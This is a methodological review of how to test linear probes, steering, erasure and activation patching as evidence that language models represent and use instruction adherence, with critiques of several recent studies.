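| Held out of training | Usually still shared | What a low score can reveal |
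|---|---|---|
| Tasks, such as every prompt about resumes | Types, wordings, templates | The probe memorised which tasks go with failure |
| Wordings, such as "avoid the word X" | Types, tasks, templates | The probe reacts to particular phrases |
| Templates, such as the order of task and instruction | Types, tasks | The probe reads layout or position |
| Instruction types | Tasks, templates | The probe reads the type, or a cue that means something different for each type |

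Testing a probe on new tasks reveals little if the instruction types repeat. The lookup table that scores 0.81 on LLaMA-2-7B's responses works equally well on new tasks because it does not use the task.

If every task appears with every instruction type, as in IFEval-simple, holding out one type still leaves all of its tasks in the training data. A stricter split holds out one type and 30 tasks, trains on the other four types and 70 tasks (280 prompts), and tests on the 30 prompts that combine the held-out type with the held-out tasks.

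A random split holds out none of these things. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). A linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy in cross-validation. But because each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark, a probe that recognised the benchmark would also score 100 percent on any random split.

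Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that a linear regression could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about chance, and they conclude that the probe had detected only format. Their data can't show this because each benchmark is paired with exactly one reasoning type, so removing one removes the other, even if the model represents reasoning types perfectly. Testing the probe on a second deductive benchmark that it had never seen would have been more informative.

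### Nine tasks in three models

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested whether models follow all instructions through one mechanism. Each of their nine tasks constrains one property of the output: character count, word count, inclusion of a given word, exclusion of a given word, JSON format, topic, sentiment, formality, or toxicity. They trained a specialist probe for each task and a general probe on all nine, in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

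The study has a good way of creating failures: it pairs a prompt with a correct response to another prompt from the same task. A 20-word sentence is therefore a success when the prompt asks for 20 words and a failure when it asks for five. If each sentence is a success as often as it is a failure, neither the prompt alone nor the response alone predicts the label. As in the crossed design for the refund rule, a linear probe then has to find a match between prompt and response that the model has already computed. However, the study uses five prompt templates per task and a standard 70/15/15 split, so the specialists were probably tested on new responses to familiar prompts.

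The general probes scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.63 in the three models, where guessing gives 0.5, and consistently did worse than the specialist probes. Transfer from one task to another was mostly weak, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which scored 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Probes worked at earlier layers for structural tasks than for tasks about meaning. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that there is no universal mechanism and that models coordinate many separate linguistic skills.

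The general scores are about what nine unrelated directions would produce. Suppose each task has its own direction, all at right angles, with equal noise along each. A general probe must combine them into one direction. On any given example, only one of the nine parts carries a signal, but all nine add noise, so the ratio of signal to noise falls by a factor of √9 = 3. With normally distributed noise and k tasks, this gives

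general score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(specialist score) / √k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is the same for accuracy and AUROC. The accuracies of 0.85 to 0.95 that Rocchetti and Ferrara found within the response would become 0.64 to 0.71. The general probes' above-chance scores are therefore no evidence of anything shared between tasks, although a weak shared direction could produce similar numbers.

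Two of their other experiments support the conclusion less well. One compares the task data with open-ended text to test whether the probes detect satisfied instructions or general features of language. Llama's signals looked fairly specific to instructions, while Qwen's relied heavily on general features. But only the task data has a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), so a probe that responds to those markers could look specific to instructions. Putting open-ended requests such as "Write a sentence" inside the same template would fix this.

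The other experiment, which they call causal ablation, removes the directions used by one task's probe and measures how much accuracy another task's probe loses. Few pairs of tasks showed a dependence, and it was often one-way. The experiment shows which probes rely on overlapping directions. It measures a probe's accuracy rather than the model's adherence, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on those directions.

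### Instructions with opposite requirements

Word inclusion and word exclusion are the most useful pair among the nine tasks. They use the same 16 words and similar sentences, so a probe that detects only repeated words would rank cases backwards on one of the two. An adherence probe should score above 0.5 on both.

Rocchetti and Ferrara give the scores for this pair only as cells in a heatmap, without discussing them. They also measured how much the directions used by different tasks' probes overlap. This measure ignores sign, so two probes that used the same cue in opposite ways would score as almost identical. No two tasks were very similar in any model, and inclusion and exclusion fell into the same broad group only in Gemma. This is evidence against both probes relying on a single repeated-word direction. It isn't decisive, because each task's directions came from its own best layer,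 and the same cue may have different directions at different layers.

The exclusion labels also need checking before anyone reuses this data. A sentence written to avoid "cat" will rarely contain "smoker", so it usually still complies when paired with the prompt "do not use smoker". If swapped pairs were labelled as failures just because they were swapped, many of those labels are wrong. The listed check, "word not in s", would also be too strict if it is literal Python code, because it would reject a sentence containing "education" when the excluded word is "cat".

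A model may represent the intended property at some layers even if a probe's predictions reverse at another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was nearly perfect on the original statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 from layers 4 to 10, but it worked well in the middle layers. An early-layer probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would reverse in this way. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10 percent for a direction that doesn't reverse. The non-reversing direction dominated later in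 the model.

An adherence study should therefore run the inclusion-exclusion test at every layer. It can also choose other pairs of instructions for which a suspected cue changes sides:

| Suspected cue | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| The response repeats the instruction's word | Include the word | Exclude the word |
| The response is long | At least 300 words | At most 100 words |
| The response contains braces | Answer in JSON | Do not use JSON |

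The benchmark in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides 41 such pairs of incompatible instructions, such as using emojis and avoiding them, with a program to check each one. Used alone, the instructions would give a probe few failures to learn from, because all eight models in the study followed them at least 94 percent of the time. Failures became common only when the operator gave one instruction of a pair and the user gave the other.

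### Predicting adherence before the response

Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes scored near 0.5 before the response. This would be evidence against planning only if the probed model had written the responses itself, and their appendix shows that it did not write most of them.

The study ran a fixed set of responses through the probed model, each in a single pass. For topic, sentiment, register and toxicity, the text came from existing collections, such as news articles and film reviews. For the other five tasks, four language models wrote some or all of it. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, was also a probed model, but even its responses don't include real failures to follow an instruction, because the study takes a response that succeeded under one prompt and labels it a failure under another.

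Each prompt therefore has about as many successes as failures, regardless of the answer the model had planned. Neither this study nor the one by Heo and colleagues establishes whether models represent their own adherence in advance, because instruction type alone could explain Heo and colleagues' scores.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models contradictory instructions from the operator and the user, let them respond, and trained probes to predict which instruction the models would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best linear probe at the last prompt token had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier reached 0.80 when given only the pair of instructions, the phrasing of both messages, and which instruction came from the operator. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

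The gap of 17 points probably overstates what the activations add. The baseline adds one score for the pair and another for whether the operator gave the first or second instruction in it, so it can't represent a model that simply prefers some formats. Suppose a model always chooses plain English over JSON, and English over Spanish, whoever asks. The operator then wins only when asking for the option the model prefers. If the data set lists JSON first in one pair and English first in the other, the operator loses with the first instruction of one pair and wins with the first of the other. This is the same exclusive-or as in the table of rules and topics. The baseline scores 0.5 on it, while a probe that recognises the operator's instruction would be right every time.

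Results at another token position make this explanation more plausible. On Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained and tested at the same position remained accurate, apparently even at the end of the operator's message. At that point the model had not yet processed the user's message, so the probe could use only the operator's request and its wording.

The remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately for each pair of instructions and each assignment of the two to operator and user. Each group has 1,250 prompts (50 tasks in 25 combinations of phrasing), which is plenty when both outcomes occur. If the probe still predicts the outcome on new tasks within these groups and within a single phrasing, the activations before the response contain more than the identity of the instructions.

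### What a failed transfer shows

A low score on a new type is easy to misread if the comparison is a pooled score on familiar types. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also report how well probes transfer between categories of instruction, such as formatting and tone. These are the balanced accuracies:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, all categories together | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Trained and tested within one category, average | 0.68 | 0.65 |
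| Tested on a different category, average | 0.50 | 0.56 |

More than half of the drop from the pooled score already appears when a probe is trained and tested within one category. Such a probe can't use differences between categories, and it has less training data. The remaining loss, from changing category, is 0.18 for Qwen and 0.09 for GPT-OSS. For adherence, the right comparison is between a probe's AUROC on an unseen type and the AUROC of a probe trained on that type, with both tested on new tasks.

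A remaining loss shows that the study found no shared linear direction with its data, layer and training method. The information could still be there in a non-linear form. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using 19 kinds of internal signal. They separated transfer to a new data set of the same kind, such as from one trivia set to another, from transfer between short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These are three of the average AUROC scores for Qwen3-8B:

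| Signal given to the probe | New data set, same kind of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Last response token's activation | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the response | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Three summary numbers | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Two of the three summary numbers measure how much the activations vary between layers, and the third measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The probe on the last activation lost most of its advantage over chance on new kinds of question, but a non-linear summary of the same run still worked, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the run lacked a general signal about correctness. A more powerful probe may not help, because probes with hidden layers generally transferred worse than linear ones. The ranking of signals also differed between Qwen and Gemma.

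The first column resembles a test on new tasks with familiar instruction types. A researcher who looked only at that column would choose the attention signal, even though it did worst of the three on new kinds of questions.

Each instruction type might also have its own direction. Researchers often support this explanation by showing that probes trained on different types point in different directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of correctness probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which it calls near-orthogonal, and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so some of these pairs may be fairly well aligned.

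Low cosine similarity between probes for two instruction types is weak evidence that the model represents adherence differently for each. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes by three methods on the same activations and labels. All three methods predicted the outcome, with peak accuracies between 0.81 and 0.97, but the average cosine similarity between probes from two methods was between 0.02 and 0.30. Probes for the same property can therefore be almost at right angles to each other.

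Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a better measure. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data ignores differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary. In one study, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

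Ying and colleagues also show that a probe trained on one type can fail on another even when a single direction works for all types. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts within fiction, worked on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one.

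However, a joint probe is trained on every type it is tested on, so it may be a mixture of separate directions. Under the formula for unrelated directions, mixing seven would reduce scores from 0.99 to 0.81, which is below what Ying and colleagues found. But the formula assumes equal noise in every direction, and the activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so mixing may reduce scores much less.

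Researchers can tell a shared direction from a mixture by training the probe on all instruction types but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each type. Heo and colleagues did this with categories of instruction and got average scores near chance, which is better evidence against a shared linear direction than failed transfer between pairs of categories.

### What a successful transfer shows

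Holding out an instruction type exposes only confounds that change between types. A probe that relies on a confound the types share will transfer to the new type. Suppose that, for each of two instruction types, the prompt contains an extra demand in 60 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes. A probe that detects only the extra demand then has an AUROC of 0.70 on both the type it was trained on and the new one.

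Rocchetti and Ferrara's best transfer result could have such an explanation. Their examples of failure are responses written for a different request, so a prompt asking for sports news might be paired with an article about banking. The model will tend to assign such a response a low probability, and a probe that detects improbable text could transfer from topic instructions to sentiment instructions without representing either. Comparing the probe with the response's perplexity given the prompt would test this. Sentences that break an exclusion instruction need not be improbable, so the transfer to that task is harder to explain this way.

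Transfer to a new instruction type is more convincing if the researcher has matched length and difficulty within that type, and has included pairs of types in which the remaining cues accompany adherence in one and violation in the other. A high score on the new type doesn't rule out directions specific to each type alongside a general one. After Ying and colleagues removed four general directions from the activations, probes trained on one kind of truth still worked on that kind but fell towards chance on the others.

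The number of instruction types limits the precision of any such result, because 1,000 prompts of one new type still test transfer to only one type. If scores vary between types with a standard deviation of 0.15, a study needs about nine held-out types for an average AUROC of 0.60 to be two standard errors above chance, and about 36 for an average of 0.55. IFEval's 25 types would be enough for the first case but not the second, and IFBench's 58 would be enough for both. These figures assume the types are independent, so near-duplicates such as "all capitals" and "all lower case" add less information than two unrelated types would.

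For a probe of applicability, new instruction types are new conditions and new actions. A probe trained on the 16-cell design might have learned only that refund rules go with refund questions and delivery rules with delivery questions. Testing it on rules about invoices and warranties, with new messages and decoys, would show whether it detects a match between rule and message more generally. Replacing the JSON and prose actions with English and Spanish ones would test whether the probe depends on the action. The two changes need separate tests before a combined one, because a failure on the combined test would not show which change caused it.

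## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe can detect whether new rules about invoices and warranties apply, this shows only that the activations contain that information. The later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the response changes.

### Decodable information that the answer does not use

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 if the refund rule applies and −1 if it doesn't. The second determines whether the next layer prepares JSON or prose. A probe that reads the first number is always right about whether the rule applies, but changing that number has no effect on the response. The same thing can happen in real activations, which have thousands of numbers, because each later component multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, and changes along some directions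 barely affect the result.

*Represented but misread* (November 2026) documents such a case with negated statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The study asked language models whether the statements in 748 true-false pairs were true, and trained probes on the last prompt token, where the model produces its answer. It tested base models, which only predict text, and the same models after fine-tuning on example dialogues. This report converts the study's results to AUROC from a measure used in psychology. For the answers, AUROC is based on ranking statements by the model's preference for "True" over "False".

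| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The Apertus base model preferred "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones, although a linear probe at the same token separated the two perfectly. A probe trained on statements without negation reversed on negated ones, with an AUROC of 0.16, much like the early-layer probe of Poulis and colleagues. Apertus's answers may also have depended only on whether the city and the country belong together, but the study didn't check this statement by statement. The base models of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered perfectly, and their probes also scored 1.00, so we can't tell from a probe's score which models use the information.

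The study then deliberately created this difference by fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of news articles written by people or by AI. On a separate set of newspaper texts, the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.48 without the examples and 0.94 with them. Probes at the last prompt token scored at least 0.98 in both cases, so the examples taught the model to use a distinction it already represented.

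A signal can also affect behaviour but lose to a stronger one. The robot models in *Beyond Linear Decodability* encode which object the instruction names, but usually reach for the object they are used to picking up. To isolate the instruction's signal, the researchers showed a model the same scene under two instructions, one naming object A and the other object B. For each instruction, they subtracted the activation on B from the activation on A:

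instruction signal = ½ × [(A − B when told A) − (A − B when told B)]

The objects' appearance and the model's habitual preference are the same under both instructions, so they cancel. Amplifying the remaining signal raised the success rate from 3.8 to 53.0 percent without retraining. The researchers conclude that the model was already using the signal but that its habitual preference outweighed it. The result fits this conclusion, but enough amplification might also make a model respond to a signal it doesn't normally use.

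The 16-cell design for the refund and delivery rules allows the same kind of subtraction. The average activation in the eight cells where the rule applies, minus the average in the other eight, gives a direction for applicability. The rule, topic, trigger word and required format cancel because the design balances them between the two groups.

### Steering towards an instruction

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, found a direction for each instruction by subtracting the activation of a request without the instruction from the activation of the same request with it. They averaged these differences over many requests and scaled the result to length 1, which gives u. Then they changed each activation h to

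h_new = h + (z̄ − h · u) u

where z̄ is the average of h · u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 5 and an activation has a value of 2 along u, the formula adds 3u. For format instructions, they did this at one layer and every token position.

The steering experiment used four small models and 163 IFEval prompts about format. Without the written instruction, the models met the format requirement by accident about 10 percent of the time, for example by using no commas. Steering raised this to about 30 percent. With the written instruction, the models already complied 60 to 90 percent of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four. Steering toward brevity shortened responses more as its strength increased. In one example, Phi-3 described a film plot in 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40.

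Stolfo and colleagues found that adding the direction for excluding a word raised the probability of that word, so they subtracted the direction for including it instead. The exclusion direction could still have been a good probe for whether an exclusion instruction was present, even though adding it pushes the model to break that instruction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, report that other directions which detect a concept can also promote the opposite behaviour.

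He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, steered with several directions at once. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. For each instruction, they selected the features that most often switched on when they added it to 800 texts. The steering formula is

h_new = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

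where each v is a feature's direction and each α is by default its average strength on prompts with the instruction. Across translation, summary and keyword tasks, the steered models followed the instruction fully more than 30 percent of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini as judge.

Steering with a single feature never worked, even with one that responds to text about translation. For translation into French, five features achieved almost nothing, 15 worked best, and more than 15 made the results worse. He et al. take this as evidence that an instruction consists of several concepts. However, several of the chosen features just respond to words such as "French" and "France", or to French text. Steering worked best at the last layer. In Gemma-2-2B, moving it one layer earlier cut the share of responses that at least partly followed the instruction from 64 to 33 percent.

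Success at the last layer is weak evidence about how a model processes instructions, because little processing remains. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix U to get a score for each possible next token:

U(h + αd) = Uh + αUd

The second term is the same for every prompt, so adding d changes a given token's score by the same amount whatever the user asked and whether or not a rule applies. Heo and colleagues also steered at the last layer, so this limits their result too.

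Both studies used instructions that apply to every request, so neither could isolate applicability. Subtracting the activations for a prompt without "answer in JSON" from those for a prompt with it gives a direction that combines the instruction's presence with the requested format. For example, Stolfo and colleagues' JSON direction most strongly promotes tokens such as an opening bracket and the word "json".

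### Choosing control directions

Researchers often compare a probe's direction with random ones. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so a random direction has little chance of matching any particular direction the model uses. A small step along it usually does very little, while a large step can damage the output, as seems to have happened in Heo and colleagues' experiment. In that case, outperforming random directions may show only that the probe's direction does less damage.

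*Represented but misread* used stricter controls. Half of its 100 control directions were random combinations of the 20 directions along which the activations vary most. The others were differences between the average activations of two random halves of the texts in each class, so they came from the same procedure as the real direction but had no meaning. The study also matched step sizes in two ways, by length and by size relative to how much activations vary along the step's direction. For example, a step of length 5 is modest if activations have a standard deviation of 10 along that direction, but extreme if the standard deviation is 1.

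As a positive control, the study also steered along the direction that best follows the model's own answers. If this control fails, a null result for the probe's direction means little. Steering along the positive control direction beat the length-matched controls in 21 of 25 combinations of model, task and layer, but beat the other controls in only 16.

For negated statements, steering along the truth direction had these effects on the preference for "True":

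| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.09 | +1.07 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.14 | +0.36 |

The units are natural log-odds, so +1.07 nearly triples the odds of "True". Only the effects after fine-tuning clearly exceeded the controls, which is consistent with the model using the information in its answers only after fine-tuning. But at the last prompt token, the model's answer depends almost directly on the activation, so adding the average difference in activations between true and false statements tends to reproduce the difference already visible in the answers. The study therefore treats this result as a consistency check, not independent evidence. Steering at an earlier layer or at the statement's tokens would be a stronger test.

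Control directions should represent the specific alternatives that could explain a probe's score. For the refund rule, a researcher could build them as follows:

| Control direction | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Average activation on prompts a second model usually gets right, minus the average on those it usually gets wrong |
| Length | Messages with "in about 150 words" minus the same messages with "in about 50 words" |
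| Format | Messages with "Answer in JSON" minus the same messages with "Answer in prose" |
| Control task | The applicability probe retrained after a coin toss for each scenario decides whether to reverse its labels |

These controls should all come from the same layer and token position as the applicability direction, with steps matched in both ways. As with label shuffles, the researcher should use separate scenarios to choose the layer and strength, and run the same search for each control.

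### Steering under reversed actions

Even these controls leave a problem. Under the ordinary refund rule, a direction for applicability and a direction for JSON both make JSON more likely. The reversed rule, which asks for prose if the user wants a refund and JSON otherwise, separates them. The table lists the format that each direction should make more likely:

| Direction added | Refund rule: JSON if it applies | Refund rule: prose if it applies | Delivery rule: JSON if it applies | Delivery rule: prose if it applies |
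|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | JSON | prose | JSON | prose |
| JSON format | JSON | JSON | JSON | JSON |
| The user is asking about a refund | JSON | prose | prose | JSON |
| The model will comply | the required format | the required format | the required format | the required format |

The researcher can distinguish a direction for the topic of refunds from one for applicability only by trying the delivery rule. A direction for compliance pushes some responses towards JSON and others towards prose under every rule. Half of the messages require JSON and half require prose, so these effects roughly cancel on average. A direction for easy tasks might do the same.

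The most informative messages are those where the rule does not apply, because adding the applicability direction should then change the format. Suppose a model writes JSON for 10 percent of these messages under the ordinary rule and 80 percent under the reversed one, and steering towards "applies" changes these rates to 50 and 45 percent. The changes are +40 and −35 points. Half their difference, 37.5 points, measures the effect of applicability, and half their sum, 2.5 points, measures the push towards JSON under both rules.

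The half-difference can be large even when steering only damages the model. If the damage is so bad that the model always writes prose, the two rates fall to 0, which are changes of −10 and −80 points, and half their difference is still 35 points. A researcher should therefore also require JSON to become more common under one version of the rule and less common under the other. Subtracting the direction from messages where the rule does apply should have the opposite effects.

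The researcher also has to steer at a layer before the model turns the condition into an answer. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's tests of Gemma-3-4B, this happened between layers 22 and 23. After that point, steering along even a perfect applicability direction might have no effect.

A researcher can measure the effect from the probability of an opening brace before the model responds, or from the finished text. The probability can reveal small effects, but it misses cases where the model writes a sentence before the JSON. A researcher who uses the finished text also needs to check that it is still coherent, because a program that only searches for braces might count an incoherent response as JSON. Stolfo and colleagues found a few steered responses that repeated themselves or consisted of nonsense.

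### Erasing what the probe reads

Steering shows what a direction can do if a researcher pushes on it. Erasure tests whether the model needs the information for its ordinary behaviour. The simplest version removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights w:

h_new = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Afterwards, w · h_new is 0 for every prompt, so this probe gives them all the same score. The model then continues from the altered activation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this approach amnesic probing. They removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened the model's predictions.

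Removing one direction is rarely enough, because another probe may find the same information in other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. This can remove many directions, so the control has to remove the same number of directions unrelated to the property.

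Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to do it in one step, in *LEACE*. A linear probe can't beat a constant guess if both classes have the same average activation. For a yes-or-no label, their method, which changes the activations as little as possible, becomes

h_new = h − δ × [δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how far an activation lies towards one class, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. The two averages are then equal.

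For the refund rule, the test should measure how strongly the response format depends on the condition. Suppose that, under the ordinary rule, a model writes JSON for 90 percent of messages that meet the condition and 5 percent of the others. If the model uses the erased information, erasure should shrink this 85-point gap and the corresponding gap under the reversed rule. Its response to a plain "Answer in JSON" should stay the same. If that changes too, the erasure has removed information about format or damaged the model more generally.

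Erasure often removes more than its target. Suppose an activation has one number for whether the rule applies (+1 or −1) and another for the format the model plans to write (+1 for JSON, −1 for prose). Suppose also that, in ordinary data, the model writes JSON in 90 percent of cases where the rule applies and never otherwise. The averages for the two classes, rule applies and rule doesn't apply, then differ by 2 on the first number and 1.8 on the second. Removing the direction (2, 1.8) shrinks the format number from +1 to about +0.06 when the rule applies and the model plans JSON, and from −1 to about −0.06 when the rule doesn't apply and the model plans prose. A model that used only the format number would lose its behaviour, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had used applicability.

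A better erasure method can't avoid this on the same data. As long as format remains readable and correlates with the label, a linear probe can use it to predict the label, so a method that defeats every linear probe must also disturb format. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that probe-based removal can destroy other features the model needs, even under favourable conditions. Fitting the erasure on all 16 cells solves the problem for format, which is then unrelated to applicability, but features that the design doesn't balance can still cause it.

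A null result can also mislead. Whether a rule applies depends on the rule and the user's message, which both stay in the prompt. If a researcher erases the information about applicability at layer 15, attention at layer 16 can recompute it from the two. The researcher should therefore erase it at every layer from the first where a probe can read it, and at every position from the user's message onwards. Even then, the method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may use information that is encoded non-linearly. Probes with hidden layers can check for this after the erasure, but they may compute applicability themselves from the rule and the message's topic.

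The outcome to measure is the model's own behaviour and not the accuracy of other probes, as in Rocchetti and Ferrara's removal test.

### Patching activations between runs

Patching copies an activation from one run, the source, into another, the target:

h_target(layer ℓ, position t) ← h_source(layer ℓ, position s)

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model (the source) into another (the target). Researchers then measure how far the target's output moves towards the source's. The method requires no training, and the copied activation is one the model actually produced. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Patches of Nonlinearity* to find where models store an instruction. They tested OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters at three stages of training.

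Two pairs of the tasks used the same queries with different instructions. Given an adjective, the model had to state either its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it had to either name a typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. Four other tasks, such as counting the objects in a sentence, came from a standard benchmark.

The source run contained the instruction and the query. The target run had a single filler token in place of the instruction. They copied the activation from the instruction's final punctuation mark into the filler's position, and measured

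effect = 1/rank after patching − 1/rank before patching

where rank is the correct answer's place among all possible next tokens. Moving it from tenth place to second, for example, counts as 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. They also recorded the answer's raw score but relied on it less, because an activation with large values can raise every token's score at once.

Activations from certain layers let the model partly recover the task, even though the instruction's other words were gone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these activations instruction vectors and conclude that the model summarises an instruction before it reads the query. A linear probe could tell the tasks apart from these activations with over 98 percent accuracy, using 200 rephrasings of each instruction. The base models had this ability too. (Shared words such as "antonym" would help a probe here.)

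Their most important finding for probing concerns pairs of layers. They report that copying two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of copying each alone:

effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

The strength of this evidence varies a lot between tasks. These are three of the average effects in the one-billion-parameter models. Some single-layer effects are known only to be no larger than the smallest effect on the paper's list of the ten strongest combinations:

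| Task and model | Layers | Effect of each alone | Effect together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the animal fly? Base model | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 each | 0.17 |
| Typical colour, base model | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Antonym, after fine-tuning | 3 and 14 | 0.14 and at most 0.08 | 0.14 |

The pair clearly exceeds the sum in the first row but falls well short of it in the second. In the third, adding layer 14 contributes nothing, so the inequality holds only if layer 14 has no positive effect by itself.

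Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality held significantly for every model and task, but their test doesn't support this. They recorded whether the inequality held (1) or not (0) for each prompt and ran a t-test on the results. By this reference's own calculation, their published t-values exactly match a test that compares the average of 100 such values with 50 instead of 0.5. That test is "significant" for any data, because the average can't exceed 1. The t-values imply that the inequality held for about 57 of 100 prompts in the first row of the table and 44 in the second. For layers 3 and 4 on object counting in the base model, the t-value of −4,999 implies that it held for only one prompt.

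The general claim is therefore unproven, but the result for flying animals makes a negative result at one layer unconvincing. On that task, copying only layer 4 or only layer 8 had little effect, while copying both had the largest effect. A plausible reason is that the query's tokens read the instruction at several layers. After a copy at layer 4, the filler's activation would drift from the source's because the rest of the instruction is missing, and a second copy at layer 8 would correct it. Erasure has the opposite problem, because erasing one of two layers may change nothing if either is enough by itself.

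The choice of which position to patch can also hide an effect. The instruction about flying animals has two sentences, and the second asks for "yes" or "no". Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the strongest attention links from each token to the answer and found more from the full stop after the first sentence than from the final full stop, where they had patched. They also found that different instructions used similar attention heads in the early layers and different ones later, and suggest that an instruction vector selects which later computations run. The tracing follows only the strongest links, and they ran it only on the smaller models.

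*Represented but misread* provides a clearer demonstration that location matters. It copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, which had trouble with negated statements, and calculated

share transferred = (patched score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

| Positions copied | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
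| Everything after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

Copying the activations at the statement's tokens transferred most of the improvement at layer 12 but had no effect from layer 20 onwards, because their information had already reached later positions. A researcher who patched only the statement at layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning left its representation unchanged. In Apertus, patching the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23 percent of the improvement, so the right place to patch may differ between models.

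Patching can also produce results that neither run gives alone. In the same study, models judged whether textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The AUROC was 0.62 for the Apertus base model and 0.49 for the fine-tuned one. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations from after the text, its AUROC fell to 0.37, lower than that of either unpatched model. Combining two runs can create a state that the model would never reach on its own, so the output should move towards the source run's output, and a large change by itself isn't enough.

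A study of applicability should use the same model and rule for both runs, with a source message where the rule applies and a target message where it doesn't. Copying activations between runs with the ordinary rule and runs with the reversed rule then separates the condition from the format of the upcoming response, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did with numbers. Before reporting that an activation has no effect, the researcher should patch a range of layers and positions, as well as pairs or blocks of neighbouring layers.

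### Patching only the probe's direction

Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, including the topic and the user's wording. To test a probe's direction v (with length 1), a researcher can copy only the part along v:

h_new = h_target + [v · (h_source − h_target)] v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can create an illusion. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first encodes whether the rule applies, but no later layer reads it. The second would change the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary use. The source activation is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0). Copying the whole source activation into the target changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same. But if v points equally along both numbers, copying only the part along v gives (0, 1), and the answer changes because of a number the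 model never uses in ordinary prompts.

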